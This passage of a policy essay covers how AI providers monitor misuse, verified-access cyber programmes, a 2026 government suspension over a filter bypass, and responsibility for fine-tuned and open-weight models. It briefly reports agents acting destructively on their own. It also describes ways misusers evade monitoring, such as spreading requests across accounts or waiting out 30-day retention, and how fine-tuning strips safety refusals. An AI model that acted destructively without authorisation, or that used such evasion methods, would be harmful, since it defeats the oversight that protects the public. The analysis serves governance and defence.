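Anthropic made storage compulsory for its most capable models because of this problem. In its account of the policy, Anthropic reports "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse over several months, from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of which involved agents doing destructive things on their own. Some cases involved stolen login credentials belonging to business customers. Without a history of requests, neither the provider nor the deployer would notice much, because the requests come from a real account at a respectable company and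 only a change in its normal pattern of use reveals the theft. Anthropic also lists state espionage and data extortion among the campaigns that become visible only across many requests.

Copying a model is similar. Someone who wants to train a rival model on its answers may ask nothing dangerous, and can spread the questions over many accounts so that each looks like a normal customer. The harm comes from the total volume, so a provider that can compare accounts is much more likely to detect the copying than any single deployer.

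Statements like Anthropic's are weak evidence of how common misuse is. They describe the attempts that a company caught and chose to publish, without the number of accounts it wrongly suspected or any estimate of what it missed. Providers also see prompts but rarely see outcomes, so they often can't tell whether an attack worked. And Anthropic was defending a policy that its customers disliked. But in a risk report that Axios quotes, the company called the policy "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers" and said it could hurt the business, especially if competitors didn't follow. A company would be unlikely to take that risk if the problem weren't real.

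### Objections to letting the provider watch

Customers objected to the data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. Customers told Anthropic that when they add a company to the list of those that hold their data, they have to notify all their own customers and rewrite contracts. Many also work under rules that don't allow a reviewer at an AI company to see privileged legal papers, confidential financial information or drug-safety reports. Customers also worry about trade secrets, since prompts can contain source code or merger plans.

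Security analysts at Securosis objected to the original Bedrock arrangement for a different reason. Customers had used Amazon as a neutral broker, and Securosis argued that passing their prompts to Anthropic made Amazon a "passthrough". Amazon later decided to do the reviewing itself, which answers that complaint, though customers still have to let someone outside their company read flagged text.

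One reply is that the intrusion is small because software does nearly all the reading, few people have access, and the records are deleted after 30 days. That would satisfy many businesses, but not a law firm that has promised its clients that no outsider will see their papers. The 30-day limit also lets a patient attacker wait 31 days between steps, so that the record of one step is gone before the next.

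OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved to a second reply, searching the records without giving the provider's staff access to them. In OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, the records stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or are stored on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more, for example to appeal.

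Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would search records in the customer's own cloud account and alert the customer's staff. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, the company is offering eligible customers temporary zero retention on its Fable models for their internal applications.

OpenAI can use its limited signal to decide whether to cut a customer off, while Anthropic's plan relies more on the customer to act on a flag. That works well when the culprit is a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password, because the customer wants to catch them. But if the customer is the culprit, the alert goes to the attacker. Anthropic limits this danger by deciding which customers are eligible, and its real-time filters still apply.

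Neither announcement explains whether the software can combine records from different customers. If it can't, 50 customers searching their own private logs would each see only 20 harmless requests, and the misuser from the earlier example would go undetected. If it can, the provider is linking individuals across companies, which brings back much of the privacy problem. Under a sensible compromise, each customer would review its own flags and have to report confirmed serious cases to the provider, giving the type of misuse, the time and the user's code, but not the text. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention a duty to report.

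OpenAI can also withdraw its promise of zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with advance written notice. It may then store their content in encrypted form that its staff can't read unless the law requires it. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead keep flagged content and have people read it. A deployer that has promised its users zero retention should read its contract closely and plan for such a notice.

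### Telling the other companies

Finding misuse or a fault helps other companies only if they hear about it. Partnership on AI asks providers of the most advanced restricted-access models to notify partners of significant incidents, to notify regulators and partners of critical ones, and to give outsiders a secure way to report problems. It doesn't set a deadline or define a critical incident, and notes that incident reporting practices are still emerging.

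The best-developed notices go from provider to deployer. Besides its warning emails, OpenAI sends automated alerts when a model may have moved or opened data, or destroyed something, without the customer intending it. Each alert identifies the request and the type of problem, and shows whether OpenAI registered a block. OpenAI warns in its documentation that a registered block doesn't confirm that the model stopped working. An agent can do a lot of damage in the minutes before someone reads an alert, so a deployer needs its own way to shut the agent down. To receive API alerts automatically, a deployer must subscribe separately for each project. If the deployer has zero data retention, the alerts don't include a written explanation.

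Reports from deployers to providers have much less support. Suppose a nurse reports that a summary left out a patient's penicillin allergy. The software company would have to work out whether its own code or the model caused the error before it could send the provider a useful report. It might instead add an allergy check without telling the provider, because admitting a fault is embarrassing and investigating it takes time. Partnership on AI's guidance gives the company a channel for reporting, but no deadline. Incident reporting laws mostly require reports to regulators, which doesn't by itself warn other hospitals.

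Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why knowledge of risks fails to reach the organisation that uses a system. Companies keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. Some don't know they have created a risk. Some risks come from combining parts made by different companies, so they appear only once someone uses the finished product. A duty to give notice would help with the first problem, but the third needs someone to investigate after the fact, with records from several companies.

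Some parties have no obvious way to share what they find. If Amazon's reviewers discover a new way around Claude Fable's filters, they would have to describe it to Anthropic without passing on the customer's prompts. When a provider blocks a user in one app, the other 49 deployers in the earlier example may never find out. Telling them would require an identifier for the user that all of them recognised, and a mistaken flag could then lock an innocent person out of every app. A company that publishes open-weight models often has no customer list, so it can only post a warning and hope that the people running the model read it.

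## Use restrictions and control over who gets access

Use restrictions apply before people can use a model, while filters and monitoring deal with what they do afterward. Most restrictions start as a provider's written policy and become weaker or stronger depending on who has to apply them downstream.

### How a rule reaches the user

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers developers who build on its API, customers who get Claude through a cloud reseller, and end users of products that contain Claude, including a patient who chats with a clinic's assistant and has never heard of Anthropic. Anthropic usually has no direct contract with that patient, so the deployer has to write the rules into its own terms and enforce them.

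Some of Anthropic's rules ban a use for everyone, such as weapons development or hacking without the system owner's permission. Others attach conditions to uses Anthropic allows. The conditions for "high-risk" uses apply to recommendations about medical treatment, credit, hiring, housing and several other areas. "A qualified person must meaningfully review" such a recommendation before anyone relies or acts on it, and the affected person must be told clearly that AI produced it.

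Elation's chart summaries probably fall outside the policy's human review and disclosure requirements, because the policy exempts summaries that aren't the final recommendation. If a hospital rebuilt the tool to suggest digoxin doses, a doctor would have to review each dose, and somebody would have to tell the patient about the AI. The policy also treats favorable and unfavorable decisions differently, so an insurer may let the software pay a claim in full without human review, but a person has to check a denial.

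Anthropic can change these duties for every deployer at once. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the current version to November 12, 2026. An earlier update applied the high-risk conditions only to outputs shown to consumers, "not for business to business interactions". An employer's internal tool for ranking job applicants might have been exempt under that wording, but the current policy lists candidate ranking and has no such exemption.

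Companies whose products let children talk to Claude have extra duties. They must follow child-safety and privacy law, state publicly that they do, and tell users they are talking to an AI. Anthropic "will periodically audit organizations for compliance with these safeguards". Every public-facing chatbot must disclose, at the start of each session or in the interface, that it is an AI, though it doesn't have to name Claude.

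Rules are strongest when a technical control enforces them. When GitHub added Claude Fable 5 to its coding assistant Copilot, it had to pass on Anthropic's 30-day storage rule. GitHub (2026) left the model off by default for business customers and treated an administrator's decision to switch it on as acknowledgement of the rule. The programmers whose prompts Anthropic would keep didn't have to agree to anything. Amazon Bedrock's storage settings also let a customer impose a stricter rule on its own staff. According to InfoQ, a company can block every retention mode except "none" across all its accounts, with exceptions for approved projects.

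No such switch exists for the duty to have a person review the output. Anthropic sees at most the prompt and the answer, and usually neither if the hospital bought the tool through Bedrock, so it can't tell whether a doctor read the suggested dose. The policy also calls everyone in the chain a "user", so it doesn't settle whether the software company or the hospital must make sure that the review takes place. The software company might add a "confirm" button and consider its duty met, while the hospital wrongly treats a click as proof of a proper review.

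A provider can penalize an account holder with a warning, slower service, usage limits, suspension or termination. Anthropic can threaten to cut off a software company's access to Claude, but it can't discipline a careless doctor who uses that company's software. Cutting off the company would also take the tool away from every careful doctor who uses it, so a provider will probably do this only in serious cases.

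### Project Glasswing and verified access at Anthropic

A provider that can't check how people use a dangerous capability can still choose who gets it. The basic method is to check the company that opens an account. When OpenAI introduced identity checks for its API in 2025, an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that they verified the organisation and not its individual users. Such checks can tie an account to a real business without identifying the person using it.

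Anthropic went much further with Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company didn't offer it to the public. In April 2026 it gave the model to roughly 50 organisations through Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people.

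In the first breach, a group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview without permission since its release, according to Fortune (2026), which cited Bloomberg. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup, to guess where the model was hosted. They reportedly didn't use it for attacks. Carefully selecting 50 partners did not stop a person who already had a login through a supplier.

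On October 6, 2026, Anthropic replaced the hand-picked list with an application process. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), existing Glasswing members move to the top tier of an expanded Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | What Anthropic checks | What approved users gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration, and a description of the security work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real |
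| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | The same, plus evidence of a testing record, such as an accreditation or certified staff | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | An in-depth review in collaboration with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software |

All three tiers include Mythos models. In April only about 50 organisations could use one. By October an independent researcher with a paid account could apply, with a two-day target for decisions. Applicants show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an identity-checking company, collects and stores both for Anthropic.

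Anthropic enforces some security requirements through software and relies on customers' statements for others. For Defense Access through the API, keys (the codes that let a program log in) must expire within seven days, and Anthropic will stop allowing keys altogether on December 15. A customer that exceeds its seat limit in the higher tiers loses the special access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. But organisations only attest that they run background checks on staff and control the devices used. Companies and government bodies that apply for their own red team (staff who play the attacker to test defences) must also confirm that somebody with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic doesn't describe any check on individual tests.

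Anthropic is strictest about customers extending their access to others. Approval covers work on the customer's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs separate approval for each service and must name a company officer who signs off on it. The firm's staff must operate the model and review the results, and clients never see raw output. A company can also apply to sell a defensive product if its customers can't direct the model, but Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that customers can prompt freely. Serving clients without approval is grounds for removal. Because the deployer's users never get the capability, Anthropic doesn't have to trust the deployer to check them.

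Cloud resellers complicate the arrangement. Approved customers on Google Cloud have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model. On Bedrock, only organisations with an exemption from data retention can currently join the programme. Anthropic says this is because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of flags that the programme requires, although Amazon's documentation describes staff reviewing flagged traffic.

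### Verified access at OpenAI

OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak Access, grew out of Trusted Access for Cyber and has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key, a physical device that confirms who is logging in. OpenAI made the key compulsory for existing individual members from October 1, 2026. The identity check includes verifying a government ID and "know your customer" screening of the kind banks do, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI rejects anyone the check shows to be under 18.

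Organisations have a separate route, in which they identify themselves, describe their professional use and accept OpenAI's special contract terms. An account owner must then switch on Daybreak for a particular project, and the software must request it explicitly. Otherwise, the normal safeguards apply. These steps help a large company confine the looser settings to its security team.

Approved users get fewer refusals, but some safeguards remain. As of early December, members at the Blue level get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, while the stronger Astra model keeps its standard safeguards for them. Red members get fewer refusals from Astra and can use a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval and accepts connections only from network addresses the customer has registered.

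Applicants have little recourse when the process goes wrong. OpenAI's support staff can't override or explain a failed identity check. After finding a technical fault in its verification, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It apologised for the disruption but didn't describe the fault, so outsiders can't tell whether the fault had let the wrong people in.

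OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". This is realistic, because an ID and a certificate show who someone is and what they have been trained to do, but not whether the owner of the network they are attacking agreed to it. The testing firm has the signed contract, and the provider relies on the firm's word and on monitoring afterwards.

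### The June 2026 order on foreign nationals

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9, and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the Fable release several times and heard no objection. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about the bypass its researchers had found. At least five other companies also called.

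Officials spent hours on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take them down. A formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and the models were unavailable by about 10 p.m.

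Resellers had no discretion. According to Amazon's notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access "for all users in all regions". GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot. An American hospital could probably have identified which employees were US citizens from its personnel records, but it could not have used that information to keep their access, because Anthropic had switched the model off for whole platforms and gave customers no way to vouch for their staff.

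Deployers could still switch models, since the order didn't affect Claude Opus 4.8 or Anthropic's other models. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that switching might require new validation or break promises to customers. It also pointed out that the order could reach far beyond people who log in to Claude. A sales tool or an automated agent might send a foreign employee's request to a controlled model, particularly if the software always moves to the newest version. The firm advised companies to find every such connection and to record when they cut it and what they used instead.

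The suspension probably did limited damage because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. *Total Recall*, from the research and consulting company Forrester, judged that most businesses hadn't yet built the model into their products. It expected that a later suspension could do more harm and treated reliance on any single frontier model as a business risk.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The engineering blog Classmethod confirmed in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that Amazon's customers also regained access to it on July 1.

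The government dropped the rule after Anthropic trained a new filter against the reported bypass, though nobody had solved the nationality problem. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models relevant to national security, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff to work alongside its testers. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is, based on how much new capability the bypass gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to find and use.

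Anthropic argued that recalling a model over every bypass as narrow as this one would stop nearly all new releases. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that a fix or a pause on Friday would have avoided the order. An official added that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration until the government had strengthened its own defences.

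The government's worry seemed reasonable, since officials had only hours to judge a report about a model unusually capable of hacking. But a rule about foreign nationals was a poor response to a bypass that an American criminal could use equally well. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the model off the market for everyone and used export controls because they knew Anthropic could only comply by withdrawing it. The article says dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this version arbitrary because no agreed test or threshold triggered it. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

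### The Pentagon's refusal of Anthropic's limits

In the June episode, the government added a restriction that the provider didn't want. A few months earlier, by contrast, Anthropic had wanted assurances that the US military wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had refused to accept restrictions. According to ConductAtlas (2026), the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a defence procurement law by February 27. The designation can limit what contracting officers may buy from Anthropic for military supply chains.

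Anthropic's general policy now bans weapons work and battlefield management, but the company can agree to looser terms with government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. So the dispute was over who makes the final decision on a few uses, and Anthropic was otherwise willing to sell.

The courts have split over two parallel designations made under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk (law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full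 appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's argument is strong. A provider that hosts its own model can change it, tighten its filters or turn it off, and a military unit can't tolerate that during an operation. In June Anthropic removed a model from every customer in one evening, although the government had ordered it to. It had also planned to degrade some of Fable 5's answers without telling users, but backed down. A general could reasonably worry that a company with strong views about weapons might interfere in other ways.

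But every provider that hosts its own model has this power, whatever its policy on weapons. The risk would justify demanding a copy that the vendor can't alter, or buying from someone else. It doesn't obviously justify labelling a vendor a supply chain danger after it has openly stated which uses it won't support, since a vendor planning to sabotage its customer would be more likely to agree to everything.

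### Who should set restrictions, and who can check them

Providers are well placed to restrict access to a dangerous capability, since they know what the model can do and can turn it off. The verification programmes suggest that they can also check organisations fairly well. They are much worse at checking facts on the customer's side, such as whether a doctor reviewed a dose, whether a network owner agreed to a test or whether an employee is a foreign national. A provider that makes rules about such facts but can't check them has to either trust its customers, as Anthropic does with medical review, or refuse everyone, as Anthropic did in June.

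A more workable division would have the provider verify the organisation, and the organisation verify its people and keep evidence that others can inspect. US rules for some risky drugs take this approach by certifying the doctors and pharmacies that handle them. In June, this division would have let a hospital certify which of its staff were US citizens and carry on. However, a deployer has a commercial reason to vouch for anyone who pays. Requiring a named officer to sign, as Anthropic does for security firms, makes a false statement riskier, but random audits would probably be a stronger deterrent. A small clinic might need its software company to run the login checks and keep the records.

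Deployers are also poorly placed to set limits on their own use when the people at risk are outsiders. An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants, for example, has little reason to add human review of its rejections voluntarily. Provider policies fill some of that gap, but a customer who dislikes one provider's terms can switch to another. Providers can also change their policies on their own, as Anthropic did when it dropped and then restored parts of its coverage of high-risk uses. A statute binds every provider and is harder to change.

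Legal limits on use matter most when the customer is the government. If Congress banned a type of domestic surveillance, the Pentagon couldn't avoid the ban by switching to a more willing vendor, and Anthropic wouldn't have to decide by itself how a military may act. Anthropic has said that the government should also be able to block unsafe releases, through an open legal process based on technical facts. Officials issued the June order under export rules, without such a process and with a few hours' notice.

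A law would still need someone to check compliance. A contract clause against surveillance does little if the vendor can't see what its model does on a classified network, and giving a private company that view would raise the security problem the Pentagon complained about. Courts, congressional committees and the military's own inspectors are better suited to check the government's use because they can demand records that a vendor can't, provided someone requires the military to keep those records.

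## Responsibility for modified and openly released models

Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 in one evening because every copy ran on Anthropic's servers or those of a few cloud partners. A provider gives up part of that control when it lets customers train a model further, and nearly all of it when it publishes the weights.

### How a modifier can raise risk

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines modification broadly, covering both further training and changes around the model, such as giving it new tools. Some modifications make a model more capable. In research the paper cites, most of the techniques that developers apply after the main training run raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in the number of calculations used in training would have. Further training typically cost under 1% as much as the original training.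 A security company could therefore make a model much better at finding software flaws on a modest budget, and anyone who obtained the modified model could use it for attacks.

Other modifications weaken safeguards. Someone who wants a model that never refuses can often train the refusals away cheaply and keep most of the model's ability. Further training can also weaken safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2 further on ordinary, widely used datasets, then tested them with harmful requests. With one dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. The rate rose by 11.5 to 26.3 percentage points across all five combinations of model and dataset.

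Those models are three years old, and newer ones may hold up better. But *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) cites later research in which small amounts of further training changed a model's behaviour sharply and unexpectedly. Keeping the weights private doesn't remove the problem, since customers modified GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's own service even though OpenAI never published the model's weights.

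Suppose a hospital software company trains a model on 10,000 well-written chart summaries. It would test whether the new summaries are accurate but would probably never ask the model for something dangerous, so it wouldn't notice that the training had weakened the model's refusals. Qi and colleagues argue that such a company should invest as much in safety as the original developer did, which would be hard for a company with twenty employees.

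### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Ordinary safety training mostly teaches a model to withhold dangerous information. The information stays in the weights, so further training can recover it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed dangerous material from the data before the model's main training run, so that further training would have much less to recover. They reported that the resulting safeguards resisted tampering.

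*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtering training data makes a model more resistant to tampering. Two models can hold the same amount of information about a dangerous subject, yet further training may change one much faster than the other because the speed also depends on how a model's parameters are arranged. When the researchers changed that arrangement in an unfiltered model, they reproduced the same resistance with few resources. Filtering itself may therefore add little or no resistance. It could still be worth doing, since people who use the model without modifying it get less dangerous knowledge from it, but a provider shouldn't treat filtered training data as proof that a model is safe to publish.

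*Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls built-in safeguards promising but early-stage, and notes that even heavily protected closed models can still be jailbroken. For now, a provider should assume that a determined modifier can remove any built-in safeguard.

### Three ways to assign responsibility

Many thousands of companies, academics and hobbyists modify models. Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Williams and colleagues compare three ways for governments to deal with this.

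A government could regulate modifiers directly. It could require them to register, test the modified model for new dangers, or avoid certain training data, such as material on chemical or biological weapons. A regulator could then act against whoever created the danger instead of waiting for the provider to act. Well-meaning modifiers would also know their legal duties. But the regulator would have to monitor a very large and varied group of modifiers, and compliance would cost a start-up proportionally more than a large company. Some modifiers would leave the market and others would ignore the rules. Many modifiers also can't see how the original developer trained the model, which makes it hard for them to find or repair a safeguard they have broken.

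A government could instead make providers limit modification. Providers could check who their customers are, restrict what customers train on, watch for suspicious changes, and leave a margin in their risk assessments for improvements that others might make. There are few providers, they have money and expertise, and many already claim to do some of this. However, a regulator with power only over providers has no authority over a modifier who gets around the controls. A provider could also set up a subsidiary to do training that the rules forbid the parent company to do. Strict duties might push providers to ban modification or to store far more of their customers' data. Most of these measures are also impractical once anyone can download the weights.

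The third approach adds no new regulation and relies on voluntary guidance and on tort law, under which people can sue someone whose carelessness injured them. Guidance is quick to issue and lets officials test a rule before making it compulsory. Tort law penalises only harm that has occurred, so it doesn't burden developers whose modified models cause no harm, and it can deal with dangers nobody predicted. But an injured person would have to prove that a developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm, and the developers hold most of the evidence. Courts also develop tort rules slowly, and thousands of small developers may never read the guidance.

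Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for both providers and modifiers. Governments that regulate providers should require them to consider how others might modify a model and to add safeguards where feasible. Governments should meanwhile track harm from modified models, and regulate modifiers if the other measures are not enough.

One sketch of a rule for modifiers would cover only those who change models that the law already regulates. A modifier would have duties if it had knowingly and significantly altered the safeguards, or had other reasons to think the change could create unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the provider, a large gain in the model's abilities in a dangerous field, or heavy use of compute. The modifier would have to register and show either that the risk hadn't risen too far or that it had taken measures to control the risk.

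This order of priorities seems sensible, but the sketch doesn't cover accidental changes. The hospital software company altered its safeguards unknowingly, and without a test it has no reason to suspect a change. A better rule would require every company that offers a modified model to the public to rerun a standard set of safety tests. The provider could publish the tests with the model, as Williams and colleagues suggest in their voluntary guidance, so that even a small company could afford to run them.

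### The European Commission's one-third test

The EU's AI Act recognizes that modifying a general-purpose model can produce a new one, but doesn't specify when the company that modifies it takes on a provider's duties. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) addressed this in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A modifier becomes a provider only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

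If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models.

Suppose the hospital software company started from a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). At a common estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, the original training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the company's 10,000 summaries average 1,000 tokens each, training on them once takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The company would have to do 500,000 times as much training to reach the one-third threshold.

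If the company couldn't know or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold would drop to 3.3 × 10²², which is still about 8,000 times what the company used. So a provider that keeps its compute secret can leave companies that modify its model with a stricter limit.

Compute is a poor guide to safety because refusals can weaken after very little training. Qi and colleagues used datasets that were tiny compared with the models' original training data. A person who deliberately removed a model's safeguards could also stay far below the compute threshold, and so wouldn't become a provider under that test.

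The Commission chose a compute threshold because a company can calculate its compute in advance, while measuring a change in risk takes expertise that many modifiers lack. It set the threshold relative to the original model's compute because the same training data requires more compute on a larger model, and it didn't want to discourage people from modifying small ones. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold, expects more to do so in future, and may revise its approach.

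Under the guidelines, compute is only an indicator, so a dangerous change could count as significant even if it used little compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that removes safeguards using less compute could cite that wording to argue that it is not a provider. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

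A modifier that crosses the threshold usually has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the new model's risks. The Commission's reason is that the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large change.

Hacker and Holweg want to keep the compute threshold for deciding when a modifier becomes a provider, and add a check of likely consequences. In their example, an organisation trains a powerful existing model on hate speech and produces a much more dangerous chatbot. If only original providers had duties, nobody would have to assess the new risk, since the original provider didn't do this training. Under Hacker and Holweg's test, the modifier would become a provider if a technically informed review found major risks, however little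 compute the modification used. Training on well-chosen industrial data generally would not make the modifier a provider.

Their test would catch many of the important cases, but the modifier conducts the review and has a strong incentive to find no major risk, because finding one would give it a provider's duties. Hacker and Holweg also propose that the provider test the original model in general conditions and that the modifier test its own version in the setting where people will use it. If someone keeps a copy of the original, investigators can put the same request to both models and see which company's work caused a fault. This comparison would be harder to manipulate than a written review.

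### What a provider can still do after publishing the weights

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) examines an existing safety framework and finds that many of its measures depend on the developer keeping control of the model after release. The table sorts the main duties by what remains possible after an open release.

| Duty | What the provider can do before release | What changes once people have copies |
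|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test for dangerous abilities, including in versions with the safeguards removed | Outsiders can test too, but a bad result can't bring back the copies |
| Filtering training data | Leave out dangerous material | A modifier can train it back in |
| Documentation | Publish known faults, test results and safe uses | The provider can post updates but can't make anyone read them |
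| Filtering requests and outputs | Publish a separate filter alongside the model | Whoever runs the model can switch the filter off |
| Monitoring | Nothing | Hosts and deployers can keep logs, but nobody else sees use on a private computer |
| Revoking access | Delay or cancel the release | Existing copies keep working |
| Fixing faults | Fix what testing finds | Each deployer has to install the corrected version |

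Publishing a model can't be undone, so testing before release matters most. Tse and colleagues argue that a provider should set stricter danger limits for an open model than for a closed one, because later safeguards can't make up for a mistake. The provider should also test what the model could do after someone had tampered with it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only known frontier open-weight model whose developer reported training it for harm before release to see how dangerous it could become. Other developers may have run such tests privately, but a hospital choosing a model can't tell whether they did.

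EU law partly exempts providers of open models from documenting them, a duty they can still perform. If a model is free, open source and without systemic risk, its provider doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or separate documentation for companies that build on it. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption leaves a smaller gap in documentation than it seems to, because a provider qualifies only if it publishes information on how to use the model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) interprets this as including the model's capabilities and limitations.

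### Licences

Providers can prohibit misuse even when they can't block it. Llama-2's licence restricted how people could use the model, and many providers' terms prohibit attempts to get around safety features. Under the Commission's guidelines, an open-source licence may include safety restrictions if they are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. A model doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption if its licence allows only research or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users.

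The provider may also verify people's identity before they download the model. But the licence must let those people pass copies on, so the check covers only those who get the model directly from the provider.

There is little direct evidence on how many people obey these terms, and a provider without logs cannot easily collect any. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models. This might be because most modifiers behave well, or because nobody can tell which model produced a fake image or a malicious program, let alone whether someone had modified it. An API provider that discovers a violation can close the account the same day, whereas a licensor has to identify the violator and probably sue.

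Qi and colleagues suggest that licences could require a modified model to pass specified safety checks before release. This requirement would be easier to enforce than a ban on bad uses, because anyone can rerun the checks on a model the modifier has published. It wouldn't affect a criminal who kept the modified model private.

### Whether open release is worth the lost control

Some benefits of open release come from the provider's loss of control. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' charts to an outside company, and no provider or government can switch the model off, as happened with Fable 5 in June 2026. Researchers can study the inside of the model and check the developer's claims. People can adapt it to languages and professions that large companies neglect, and security teams can use it without waiting for approval. Tse and colleagues also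 value the spread of power beyond a few companies and countries. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind their framework, releases open models and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the benefits are real.

However, a provider that publishes a dangerous model can't correct the mistake. One person can remove the safeguards and share the result with others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may also be able to use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so an open release could harm companies that never published anything. Tse and colleagues add that running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, which mostly limits the worst misuse to well-resourced groups. This lowers the risk, but those groups include criminal gangs and hostile states.

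The best open models are now close to the best closed ones in capability, and Tse and colleagues write that open models are increasingly at the frontier. Suppose, for illustration, that the best open model trails the best closed one by six months.

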